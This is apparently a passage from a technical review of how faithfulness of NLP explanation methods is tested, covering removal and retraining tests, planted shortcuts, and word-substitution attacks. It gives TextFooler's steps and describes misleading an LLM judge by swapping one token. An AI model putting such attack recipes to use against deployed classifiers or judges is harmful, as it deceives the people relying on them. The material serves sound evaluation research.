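The guarantee holds only if the output is stable, which roughly means that the joint effects of groups of tokens shrink quickly as the groups get larger. Stability depends on how a token is partly removed, and there is no agreed way to do this. Liaw and colleagues gradually block attention to the token, which seemed compatible with stability in their tests on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model.

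Redundancy is likely to be common in long prompts, and faster computation does not solve it. A search system may retrieve five passages that all give the same date, so removing any one leaves four that still give it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that uses leave-one-out scores to separate information taken from the prompt from information already stored in the model. A passage counts as the source only if it has at least an equal share of the total positive score. If no passage has a positive score, the rule attributes everything to the model. The rule could therefore wrongly attribute a fact to the model when several passages contain it.

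Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested how well scores can distinguish claims based on the retrieved passages from claims based on the model's memory. They took answers that contained a specific value, usually a date, replaced that value with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that repeated the false value must have used the passages, and one that kept the original value must have used its memory. In six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory.

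Removing one passage at a time barely distinguished claims based on the passages from claims made from memory. Abbas and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen claim of one kind above a randomly chosen claim of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures are imprecise because each model produced only 6 to 70 claims from memory. Comparing the model's output with all the passages and with none, at the exact token in dispute, did better, with an average AUROC of 0.79. Abbas and colleagues still consider this too inaccurate to act on, because it detects whether the model could have answered without the passages, and a model that could have done so may still have taken its answer from them.

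## Removal as the yardstick for other explanations

Researchers also use removal to evaluate other kinds of explanation. They delete or mask the words that an explanation ranks highest, run the model again and measure how much its output changes. If the explanation is faithful, the change should be large. The test takes little compute and works for any ranking of words, including those based on attention weights or gradient scores. It has the same problems with redundant words and out-of-distribution inputs as removal scores do.

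### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the perturbation curve

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures that later researchers have often reused. Let r be the words that an explanation selects, and let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction when it reads the text x. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

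Suppose a classifier gives "This movie is great. I love it." a probability of 0.98 for "positive", and an explanation selects "great" and "love". If the probability is 0.55 without these two words, comprehensiveness is 0.43. If the two words alone get 0.96, sufficiency is 0.02. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (The second name is confusing, because a lower value means that the words are more nearly sufficient.)

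A heat map scores every word, so somebody has to decide how many words it "selects". DeYoung and colleagues first took the average number that human annotators had highlighted in the same dataset. To depend less on a single cut-off, they also removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and averaged the drops. This average is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), where the curve shows how the probability falls as more words disappear. For K steps,

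AOPC = 1/(K + 1) × Σₖ [m(x) − m(x without the words removed by step k)]

with k running from 0, where nothing is missing, to K. If the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.90 without "great", to 0.55 without "love" as well, and to 0.52 without "movie" as well, the drops are 0, 0.08, 0.43 and 0.46, and the AOPC is 0.24. Some researchers report the area under the curve instead, and then a lower figure is better.

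The table shows the comprehensiveness scores DeYoung and colleagues measured on five datasets, averaged over the cut-offs. Their classifier passed the text through BERT, then a recurrent network, then a single attention layer.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Checking claims against sources (FEVER) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
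| Questions about passages (MultiRC) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Commonsense questions (CoS-E) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| Inference (e-SNLI) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention clearly beat random scores only on film reviews. There it also did well on sufficiency, where lower is better, with 0.097 against 0.330 for random scores. On e-SNLI, its sufficiency was worse than random (0.583 against 0.487). Yet on five of the benchmark's seven datasets, attention weights matched the words people highlighted better than gradient or LIME scores did. DeYoung and colleagues take this as a sign that attention can be plausible without being faithful. Their classifier mixes information between words twice before it assigns the weights, so it is a hard case for attention.

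LIME came first on all five datasets, and DeYoung and colleagues remark on how well it did. But LIME computes its scores by removing words, so a removal test is bound to favour it.

### When the test resembles the method

Ju and colleagues argue that every removal test has this problem, because the test is itself an explanation method. If the test deletes only the top-ranked word, the drop it measures is that word's leave-one-out score. Leave-one-out ranks the word with the highest such score first, so no other method can beat it on this test, whatever the model does internally.

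When the test removes several words, leave-one-out can score worse than other methods because it misses words that can substitute for each other. The best score then goes to whichever method searches hardest for a set of words whose removal damages the output. According to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026), Wang and Wang (2024) made a version of this point. Optimising directly for the test result produces removal orders that change the output as much as possible but no longer describe how the model behaves.

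To show how much the details matter, Ju and colleagues compared three methods on a BERT classifier for sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and varied how the test altered the text. The first method was leave-one-out by deletion. The second, Kim and colleagues' averaging method, fills the gap with words to which BERT assigns a high probability. The third, HEDGE, splits a text into smaller and smaller phrases and scores each phrase by replacing everything else with padding tokens.

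| What the test does | Better result | Leave-one-out | Averaging | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the top words, area over the curve | Higher | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Deletes the top words, area under the curve | Lower | 0.526 | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replaces the top words, area over the curve | Higher | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replaces the top words, area under the curve | Lower | 0.666 | 0.617 | 0.702 |
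| Pads the unimportant words, adapted area over the curve | Higher | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |
| Pads the unimportant words, adapted area under the curve | Higher | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.984 |

Each method scored best when the test altered the text in the same way the method does. Leave-one-out scored best under deletion. The averaging method scored best when the test replaced words with BERT's suggestions, though its lead on the area over the curve was small (0.391 against 0.378). HEDGE scored best in both padding tests and worst in all four deletion and replacement tests.

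However, HEDGE's win did not depend only on the new replacement token. The padding tests alter the unimportant words and leave the important ones in place, so they are closer to measuring sufficiency. The experiment is good evidence that the choice between deletion and replacement can decide which method wins, but weaker evidence that this choice alone could make any method win.

Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using removal tests to compare explanations quantitatively. Their results also fit a milder conclusion. For this classifier, leave-one-out best predicts what happens when someone deletes the top fifth of the words, which is useful to anyone who cares about deletions, but it doesn't follow that leave-one-out is the most faithful method.

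### Texts whose label never changes

Another common test keeps masking words, from the highest score downwards, until the predicted class changes. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, call the result fidelity:

fidelity = 1 − average share of the tokens masked when the class changes

A 20-token text scores 0.8 if its label changes after 4 tokens are masked, and any text whose label never changes scores 0, however good the explanation is.

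One of their examples is an excerpt from a positive review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". They ranked the words by integrated gradients, a gradient score averaged over a path from an empty representation to the real one. Masking "beautiful", then "images", then "solemn" lowered the probability of "positive" from 99.1% to 97.6%, 96.4% and 71.7%. Masking "The" next raised it to 86.0%, and with only "words" left it was 94.8%. Deleting the words instead of masking them didn't change the label either. The ranking found the three words that mattered most, but its fidelity on this text is zero. The rise in probability after the third word also lowers the AOPC of any test that keeps masking.

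Crothers and colleagues measured fidelity for BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets. All figures in the table are percentages except the F1 scores, which are out of 100.

| | Film reviews (SST-2) | Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | News-site comments, toxic or not | Climate tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score, BERT | 91.0 | 90.3 | 83.6 | 65.0 |
| F1 score, RoBERTa | 92.0 | 90.7 | 83.0 | 74.6 |
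| Fidelity, BERT | 49.1 | 30.4 | 10.3 | 67.8 |
| Fidelity, RoBERTa | 45.5 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 72.2 |
| Label never changed, BERT | 35.0 | 9.0 | 88.0 | 5.5 |
| Label never changed, RoBERTa | 35.5 | 86.0 | 94.0 | 14.0 |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two models classify about equally well, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. The last two rows suggest that this is because RoBERTa kept its label on 86% of the comments even after every token was removed, and each of these counts as zero. These figures imply that, where the label did change, it took masking about 67% of the tokens for BERT and only about 16% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa would therefore be the more "interpretable" model on those comments, although anyone who used overall fidelity to measure interpretability would prefer BERT.

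The dataset also gives little reason to expect that removing words should change the label. About 91% of the comments are inoffensive, and removing words from an inoffensive comment hardly ever makes it toxic. If the sample had the same mix, BERT must have switched to "toxic" on most of the inoffensive comments after enough words were removed. That is a fault in BERT, but it raises the fidelity score. Crothers and colleagues suggest calling what these tests measure "sensitivity to iterative masking".

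They also measured how masking changes the models' internal representations, by averaging each text's token representations in the second-to-last layer before and after masking. In every case, the masked texts moved away from the originals and closer to each other. On the Wikipedia comments, the shift was smaller for RoBERTa than for BERT, which may be why RoBERTa changed its label so rarely. In a two-dimensional map of the SST-2 texts, which average 12 tokens, masking two tokens was enough to put the texts far from the originals. These measurements confirm that masked texts are unusual inputs, but not that this caused any particular change of label.

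Crothers and colleagues still accept removal tests for comparing explanations of one model, but not for comparing different models. They cite Zafar and colleagues (2021), who found that even untrained models got fidelity scores well above those for random masking. But Ju and colleagues used a single model throughout their experiment, so limiting the tests to one model does not solve the problem of choosing how to remove the words.

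### Retraining without the flagged words

Working on image classifiers, Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed a remedy for the strange inputs that removal creates. They blanked out the part of every image that an explanation had marked as important, trained a new model on the altered images, and compared its accuracy with that of a model trained after the same amount of random blanking. Because the new model was trained on images with gaps, such images are normal inputs for it. If it is less accurate than the model trained after random blanking, the explanation had picked out something useful.

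Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the test to text and fixed one of its weaknesses. For example, the scores for the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." might highlight "great". If the test masks that word everywhere, a new classifier can learn to use "liked" and remain accurate. The explanation then looks wrong, though it may have been right about the original classifier. In the revised test, they mask the top 10% of the tokens, retrain, recompute the scores with the new classifier, mask another 10%, and so on. "Liked" should get a high score in the second round and be masked too.

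One number summarises the results. It is the area between the accuracy curves for random and score-based masking, as a percentage of the largest area possible, so 0 means no better than random and 100 means that the first masks already remove everything useful. The table gives this number for a recurrent classifier with one attention layer, on most of the datasets taken from Jain and Wallace.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
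|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Anemia in discharge summaries | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| Artificial stories with three linked facts (bAbI-3) | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

Attention had the highest average on five of the eight datasets, though some of the leads are well within the margin of error, and it was clearly beaten only on SST. It did much worse in DeYoung and colleagues' evaluation, which used different classifiers and datasets and also tested something different. Retraining tests whether the masked words carried information about the label that a new classifier can't find elsewhere in the text. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already found that a recurrent network's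 attention weights help a simpler classifier, so the weights do tend to fall on informative words. Neither result proves that the original classifier used those words.

No method did well on every model and task. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored 56.7 for RoBERTa, the best of any method for that model, but −13.9 for the recurrent classifier. On bAbI-3, it was the worst method for both models. Madsen, Meade and colleagues therefore advise testing explanations separately for each model and task. They did not score RoBERTa's attention weights, because there is no agreed way to combine its heads.

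Retraining has three drawbacks. The most serious is that every result comes from a newly trained classifier, so the test cannot show whether a heat map from one deployed model is faithful. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. With nine levels of masking and five random starts, each kind of score requires 45 new classifiers per dataset, which is manageable for a small recurrent network but very hard for a large language model. Finally, the test needs an explanation for every training text, which rules out methods that are slow to compute, such as SHAP.

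The third problem is leakage. The scores explain the correct label, so the masks can reveal that label. If the test masks "bad" in the negative reviews, where it supports the label, and leaves it in the positive ones, its presence becomes a sign of a positive review. A new classifier can learn this and be accurate. Madsen, Meade and colleagues argue that leakage can only make an explanation look less faithful than it is.

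Cai and colleagues think a related problem explains a puzzling result from Hooker and colleagues, in which many popular methods did no better than random. A feature can raise the logit for the correct class and still get a negative score. Suppose part of a picture raises the logit for "kite" by 0.5 and the logit for "parachute" by 2. If both logits started at 0, the probability of "kite" falls from 0.50 to 0.18. A test that removes the highest-scoring parts first leaves this part in place, although it is informative about kites. A retrained model learns to rely on it and stays accurate.

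Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring features and removing the rest, so that higher accuracy after retraining indicates a better explanation. On three sets of images, with 90% of each image removed, all three gradient methods looked worse than random in the original test. In the reversed test, integrated gradients ranked first on all three sets. Cai and colleagues also made the test about 100 times faster by retraining only the model's last layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds. Freezing the other layers also keeps the test closer to the model being explained.

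All of this evidence comes from images, and none of it concerns attention weights. The researchers' reason for trusting the new test is also partly circular. They expected integrated gradients to score best because of its mathematical properties, and when it did, they counted that as evidence for the test. When integrated gradients later scored close to random on a transformer trained on ImageNet, they blamed the explanation method rather than the test. They may be right both times, but an independent check would be more convincing.

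### Training the model to accept masks

Training a new model for every explanation is unnecessary if the model under study can already handle missing words. Ordinary training for models like RoBERTa masks only about 15% of the tokens, and the model may stop handling masks properly once it has been trained further on complete texts. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, therefore mask tokens while they train RoBERTa on a task. They leave half the texts in each batch complete and mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in each of the others. Hase and colleagues had used a similar idea.

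They also check whether the training worked. They record the model's internal representations of randomly masked validation texts, then use a statistical test to see whether texts masked according to an explanation look different to the model. The test can detect strange inputs but can't prove that there are none. If it finds no problem, they mask the top-scoring tokens step by step, recompute the scores each time, and compare the model's performance with its performance under random masking.

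This avoids the main defects of retraining. The test applies to the actual model, and even to a single text, without further training. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar compared nine kinds of score on 16 datasets and found that scores computed by masking were generally more faithful than gradient scores. Some gradient scores also did better than they do on ordinary models.

The test is still circular, though, because it uses masking to judge masking scores. Those scores did best, as one would expect from Ju and colleagues' argument. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar accept this openly. They define importance by the effect of masking, and they include a method that searches directly for the masking order that does best on the test. Their definition is reasonable for a model with this training, because its outputs on masked texts are part of what it learned. But as with Hase and colleagues' training, a developer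 has to do this training before release, so the results are weak evidence about the ordinary models that most users have.

### Tests that remove nothing

An experimenter who already knows which words a classifier relies on can test an explanation without removing any words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) plant a shortcut in the training data, as in the example with "the" and "a" but with more elaborate rules. They invent tokens that occur nowhere else, insert them into copies of real texts, and set the label according to a rule. In the simplest version, one token means "positive" and another means "negative". In a harder version, a token decides the label only if a third token is also present. In the hardest, two tokens are always present and their order decides the label.

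The copies add 20% to the training data, so the classifier still has to learn the real task. Bastings and colleagues then check that a classifier trained with the shortcut gets almost every planted text right, and that one trained without it does no better than chance. Their BERT and recurrent classifiers all scored at least 99.7% when trained with the shortcut and 50% when trained without it. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average. They also tried shortcuts that contradicted the text's original label, so that no other word could help, and got very similar results.

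An explanation passes if it ranks the planted tokens at the top. Bastings and colleagues tested gradient scores, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LIME, each in several versions. Some of the most popular versions did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. Small technical choices, such as whether to explain the logit or the probability, made a large difference. One of their examples on ordinary text shows why some such test is needed. The word "eastwood" gets the highest score in the sentence from one gradient method, the lowest from both gradient × input and LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients.

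The planted-shortcut tests did not include attention weights, so their results neither support nor undermine attention as an explanation. For the methods tested, these results are the strongest in this area, because the right answer does not come from another explanation method. But the results are narrow. Madsen, Meade and colleagues point out that a model may behave very differently on texts with a planted clue than on texts without one. A method that finds one decisive token could still fail on a review where ten words each contribute a little to the prediction.

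Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, avoid removal by using translations. They give a multilingual classifier the same sentence pair in English and in another language, then compare the attribution scores of matching words. If the German version has "20 Uhr" for "8pm", they add the scores of the two German words and compare the sum with the score of "8pm". They argue that a faithful method should rank the matching words in about the same order in both languages.

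The results nearly reverse those of DeYoung and colleagues. Gradient × input did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.72 between languages. LIME, which did best under removal, scored 0.04, and a removal score got 0.15. However, gradient × input fell to 0.06 when Zaman and Belinkov averaged the numbers for each word instead of taking their overall length, so the results may partly reflect such technical choices.

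It also assumes that a model treats similar inputs similarly, which may not hold across languages. A score that was always high for rare words would agree well between translations even if the classifier ignored those words. Zaman and Belinkov describe translations as natural inputs for the models, but they trained the classifiers for this task only in English.

### Deletion tests on generative models

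Despite these objections, recent work on generative models still depends on deletion. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) studies a gap in existing methods, most of which count only the prompt's direct influence on the answer. When a model writes several sentences of reasoning before it answers, the prompt may affect the answer mainly through those sentences.

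Their method, CAGE, follows the influence through the intermediate text. It starts with scores from any existing method, sets the negative ones to zero, and scales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. Suppose the answer gets 0.6 of its influence from an earlier generated sentence and 0.4 from prompt sentence B, and the earlier sentence comes entirely from prompt sentence A. CAGE gives A a score of 0.6 and B a score of 0.4. A method that looks only at direct influence would give A nothing. (Setting negative scores to zero also means that CAGE cannot show which sentences counted against the answer.)

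To test CAGE, Walker and Ewetz replaced the prompt's sentences one after another with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. They used two versions of this measure, five kinds of starting scores, and Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. CAGE beat the direct method in all 80 comparisons in their main results. In each comparison, both methods used the same starting scores, so a resemblance between the test and the method is less likely to explain the difference. But a prompt with end-of-sequence tokens in place of several sentences is a very strange input, and Walker and Ewetz did not retrain the models to handle it.

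They also inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems, so that they knew which sentences mattered, and checked whether the real sentences received the scores. Their measure, coverage, is the fraction of real sentences that get between half and one and a half times an equal share of the total score. CAGE did better than the direct method in 17 of 20 comparisons. The table shows its results for the smallest Llama model, with each kind of starting score.

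| Starting scores for CAGE | Coverage (higher is better) | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.635 | 0.229 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.621 | 0.239 |
| Replacing sentences, change in all next-token probabilities | 0.483 | 0.208 |
| Replacing text with another model's predictions | 0.437 | 0.204 |
| Replacing sentences, change in the output's probability | 0.420 | 0.213 |

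The deletion and coverage tests mostly disagree about which starting scores are best (Kendall's τ between their rankings is −0.4). The three methods that replace text do best on deletion, and the two that use gradients do best on coverage. Attention appears only in combination with integrated gradients, and the combination does slightly worse than integrated gradients alone on both tests, so these results give no sign that attention adds anything. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two tests agree more, and both rank the gradient-based methods far behind the others.

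Coverage is a weak check. In Walker and Ewetz's example, real and irrelevant sentences alternate. With four real sentences and three irrelevant ones, an explanation that scored all seven equally would give each a share of 0.14. Any share from 0.125 to 0.375 counts as correct, so this explanation would get perfect coverage without distinguishing the real sentences from the irrelevant ones. CAGE may have gained partly by spreading its scores more evenly, so the deletion tests are the main evidence for it.

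## Word-substitution attacks as a probe of what a model relies on

A word-substitution attack replaces a word with a near-synonym, so the model still receives a complete sentence, unlike in a removal test. If changing one word flips the prediction, that suggests the model relied on the word but does not prove it. Many attacks also use importance scores to decide which words to change first, but a high success rate is not necessarily evidence that the scores are accurate.

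### How TextFooler chooses its words

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced an attack called TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, and researchers were still testing classifiers with it in 2025. It needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its parameters. For a text that the classifier labels correctly, it works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and score it by how much the output changes.
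2. Sort the words from the highest score down, and drop stop words such as "the", "when" and "none".
3. For the next word on the list, collect up to 50 near-synonyms, using word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. Keep those that are the same part of speech and that leave the whole sentence similar enough, as judged by a separate model.
4. Try each remaining candidate. If any of them changes the label, use the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and stop. Otherwise, keep the one that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and go back to step 3.

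The score in step 1 is the leave-one-out score, plus the rise in the new label's probability if deleting the word changes the label. This addition moves words whose deletion changes the label up the list. For example, if deleting "great" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.98 to 0.40 and raises that of "negative" from 0.02 to 0.60, the word scores 0.58 + 0.58 = 1.16.

In one example, a recurrent classifier labeled this sentence negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the label became positive. On MR, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. On full IMDB reviews, it reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing only 6.1%.

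Most of these flips seem to be real errors. When people labelled a mixture of original and altered texts, the labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI, the inference task. The substitutions may have changed the meaning of some of the remaining texts.

TextFooler's stop-word filter prevents it from replacing "none", even if the classifier depends heavily on that word, so a word that the attack doesn't replace may still be important.

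### What the ranking adds

To test whether the scores mattered, Jin and colleagues chose words at random instead of by rank and kept the share of changed words the same. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent.

| | MR | News topics (AG News) | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 86.0 | 94.2 | 89.4 |
| After the attack, deletion ranking | 11.5 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| After the attack, random words | 68.3 | 80.8 | 59.2 |
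| Share of words changed | 16.7 | 22.0 | 18.5 |

On MR, the ranked attack flipped about 87% of the correct predictions and the random one about 21%. Deletion scores therefore predict, much better than chance, which words will change the model's prediction when replaced. This is evidence for the scores because replacing a word is a different intervention from deleting it.

But the size of the advantage depends on how many words an attack may change. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) let the attacks continue through the text until they succeeded or ran out of words. The next table shows their results for BERT on MR when the only similarity requirement was that replacements come from a word's 50 nearest neighbours.

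| Order of attack | Success rate | Words changed | Runs of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.6% | 20.2% | 173 |
| Deletion score | 99.8% | 16.4% | 148 |
| Removal score × effect of the best replacement | 99.6% | 10.0% | 894 |
| No ranking: the best replacement anywhere in the text, at every step | 100% | 9.2% | 1,112 |

Here the deletion ranking hardly affects whether the attack succeeds. It mainly saves changes, and fewer than the third method does by also checking how well each word's replacements work. (On SNLI, the third method had no such advantage. It changed 6.8% of the words, against 6.6% for deletion order and 8.7% for random order.)

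These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ablation. If attacks in random order need to change only 20.2% of the words on average, many should still succeed when stopped at 16.7%. Berger and colleagues allowed less restricted and therefore more damaging replacements, which may partly explain the difference. If Jin and colleagues dropped the stop-word filter together with the ranking, their random attack may also have wasted some changes on words like "the".

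With strict similarity requirements, Berger and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 17.0% of the time when it tried words in deletion order and 16.8% in random order. Under these requirements, the average word in the attack's vocabulary has only 0.72 acceptable neighbours, even before the checks on grammar and on the whole sentence. The order in which the attack tries words makes little difference when most of them have no replacement.

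*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared five orders for replacing words while keeping the allowed replacements fixed. The replacements came from word vectors or from one of two dictionaries, HowNet and WordNet, and each source had its own similarity checks. The table shows the percentage of attacks on BERT that succeeded.

| Order of attack | Yelp: vectors | Yelp: HowNet | Yelp: WordNet | MR: vectors | MR: HowNet | MR: WordNet |
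|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.9 | 72.3 | 53.9 | 17.6 | 48.8 | 53.4 |
| Deletion score | 33.7 | 91.9 | 54.3 | 17.0 | 53.6 | 54.0 |
| Unknown-token score | 33.2 | 92.3 | 55.3 | 17.8 | 53.6 | 55.6 |
| Gradient score | 33.2 | 77.6 | 53.7 | 19.8 | 56.6 | 53.4 |
| Unknown-token score × effect of the best replacement | 35.3 | 95.1 | 58.2 | 21.0 | 73.6 | 58.2 |

Random order is within a point of deletion order in three of the six columns but almost 20 points behind on Yelp with HowNet. These attacks could run the model any number of times, so they could reach the decisive words in any order. Order probably matters when early changes use up the amount of change that the similarity checks allow. Yelp reviews are long and HowNet offers many replacements, so a random attack can use a lot of that amount on words that don't affect the prediction.

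The gradient score does better than the deletion score in two columns and much worse in one, so the table does not show which is the better guide to the classifier. The last row has the highest value in every column. As in Berger and colleagues' MR results, knowing which words have damaging replacements helps, and a score for the original word alone does not provide this information.

### A score that ignores the rest of the text

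An attack can also work well with scores that cannot be faithful. *CRank* (Chen and Liu, 2021) was designed to reduce the number of times an attack has to run the classifier. It keeps only the word being scored, surrounds it with six masks, and uses the classifier's confidence as the score, rather than masking that word in the text. The word "dumb" then has a single score for a given label, which the attack can reuse in every text that contains it.

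They tested this on convolutional and recurrent classifiers, using character edits that make words unrecognisable. On average, attacks using the removal score succeeded on 66.87% of the texts and took 102 runs per success, while those using the reusable score succeeded on 65.91% and took 25. The reusable score did worse than the removal score on IMDB (62.79% against 73.17%) but better on AG News (59.37% against 51.53%).

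A word score that is the same in every text cannot explain how the classifier handled a particular text, because "great" gets the same score even in "not great". If such a score guides an attack nearly as well as one that uses context, attack success is a poor measure of faithfulness.

Chen and Liu also give an example in which ranking words by their individual effects misses the effect of a combination. A convolutional classifier labelled the phrase "or doing last year's taxes with your ex-wife" with a confidence of 0.96. Masking "taxes" lowered this to 0.71, masking "year's" to 0.84 and masking "ex-wife" to 0.88. An attack that followed this ranking and could change two words would choose "taxes" and "year's", but masking both lowered the confidence only to 0.62. Masking "taxes" and "ex-wife" lowered it to 0.49 and flipped the label. That is a drop of 0.47, compared with 0.33 for the sum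 of the two words' separate drops.

To fix this, they ranked the words again after each change. This raised the average success rate from 66.87% to 78.30% but took about two and a half times as many runs.

### Attacks that use attention

None of these comparisons includes attention weights. TextAttack, the software library used for several of them, offers only the five orders that Yoo and colleagues compared.

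Liu, Huang and Cai (2021), in *AED*, built an attack that ranks words by the attention weights of a different model from the one being attacked. They assumed that an attacker cannot see inside the classifier, so they trained a recurrent network with an attention layer to copy its labels. They then used the copy's attention weights to choose which words to replace in the classifier's input.

After 15 rounds of replacement on IMDB, the accuracy of one recurrent classifier fell from 89.63% to 69.93%, compared with 88.81% after random substitution. The accuracy of a convolutional classifier fell from 86.97% to 61.69%, compared with 84.68% after random substitution. The copy's attention weights therefore seem to carry some information about which words are worth attacking. But the random baseline may also have used worse replacements, and Liu, Huang and Cai did not compare attention with deletion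 or gradient scores. They planned to include BERT but dropped it because their version did not train well.

The convolutional classifier may have had no attention weights. Even when a classifier has them, the copy may work differently, so a successful attack using the copy's attention weights would not show that the classifier's own weights are faithful.

In *Adversarial Lens*, Dhole (December 2025) asked a generative model, LLaMA-3.1-Instruct-8B, to judge the quality of arguments and tried to mislead it by changing a single token. A small trained layer predicted the replacement token from the output of one of the model's own intermediate attention layers. In one version, the model also rewrote everything after the replacement.

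Accuracy fell from 0.42 to 0.34 when the model had only a few examples in its prompt, and from 0.60 to 0.57 after fine-tuning. With 75 test items, these are drops of about six items and two items. Some choices of layer and position raised accuracy instead, and without a comparison with random tokens it is hard to say how much the source of the replacement mattered. Dhole took replacements from attention layers but fixed the position in advance instead of ranking words by attention weight, so the experiment does not test whether attention weights identify important words.

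### Reliance and vulnerability

Suppose a classifier adds up a fixed contribution from each word and labels the text "positive" if the total is above zero. In "a great film", "great" contributes 1.5 and the other words contribute nothing.

| Word | Contribution | Replacement | Contribution of the replacement | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.5 | terrific | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| film | 0 | flick | −2 | −2 |

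Changing "film" to "flick" lowers the total from 1.5 to −0.5 and flips the label, even though the classifier did not rely on "film". A heat map that gives "film" a score of zero is therefore correct. The label flips because of how the classifier treats "flick", which was not in the original text. Someone who sees only the attack might wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on "film".

For a classifier like this one,

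change in the total = contribution of the new word − contribution of the old word

Only the second term concerns the original prediction, so a word's vulnerability can differ from its importance. "Film" is vulnerable but unimportant, because it has a damaging near-synonym. The classifier relies completely on "great", but if every near-synonym contributes about as much, no substitution for it will succeed.

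TextFooler would start with "great", because it has the highest deletion score. It would change the word to "terrific", which lowers the probability slightly, then change "film" to "flick" and stop. The result is "a terrific flick", with two altered words, although one was enough. TextFooler never goes back to undo unnecessary changes, so its list of altered words can include words that aren't vulnerable.

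In a real network, words interact and there is no table of contributions to consult. Masking the original word gives a rough way to separate the two cases. In an example from Crothers and colleagues, BERT assigned a news item about a "recall vote" in Venezuela to world news. Changing "vote" to "election" moved it to business news, and so did masking "vote". The loss of "vote" was enough to change the label, so this attack did find a word that the prediction depended on. If masking had left the label alone, the replacement would have been the more likely cause. (The check inherits the problems of removal scores.)

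### Finding the altered words

When an attack changes a classifier's prediction by swapping in "flick" to make "a terrific flick", the new prediction depends on that word, so a faithful explanation should give it a high score. An experimenter knows which words the attack changed and can check whether an explanation method finds them.

Tuck and Verma (2025) did this in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, as part of an attack-detection system presented at AAAI 2026. They attacked RoBERTa and a related model, DeBERTa, on IMDB film reviews, Yelp reviews and news topics. Two of the attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, replace whole words, while DeepWordBug alters spelling. They kept only the successful attacks.

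They ranked the words of each attacked text in four ways: by the size of the gradient, by attention rollout, by a mixture of attention weights and their gradients called Grad-SAM, and at random. To grade a ranking, they used normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from research on search engines. In its usual form, each altered word earns credit according to its rank, and the total is divided by the best possible total:

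NDCG = Σ 1/log₂(rank + 1) / best possible sum

Suppose an attack changed two words. If a method ranks them first and fourth, the sum is 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. The best possible sum, for first and second place, is 1.63, so the NDCG is 1.43 / 1.63 = 0.88. If the method ranks them tenth and twentieth, the NDCG is 0.32.

The gradient ranking did best for all three attacks. Attention rollout was notably worse on the two attacks that replace whole words but was competitive on the one that alters spelling. On Yelp reviews with RoBERTa, the 20 words with the largest gradients included more than 80% of the altered words when the attack had changed one to six words. The top 20 by attention rollout included less than 40% in the most heavily altered texts.

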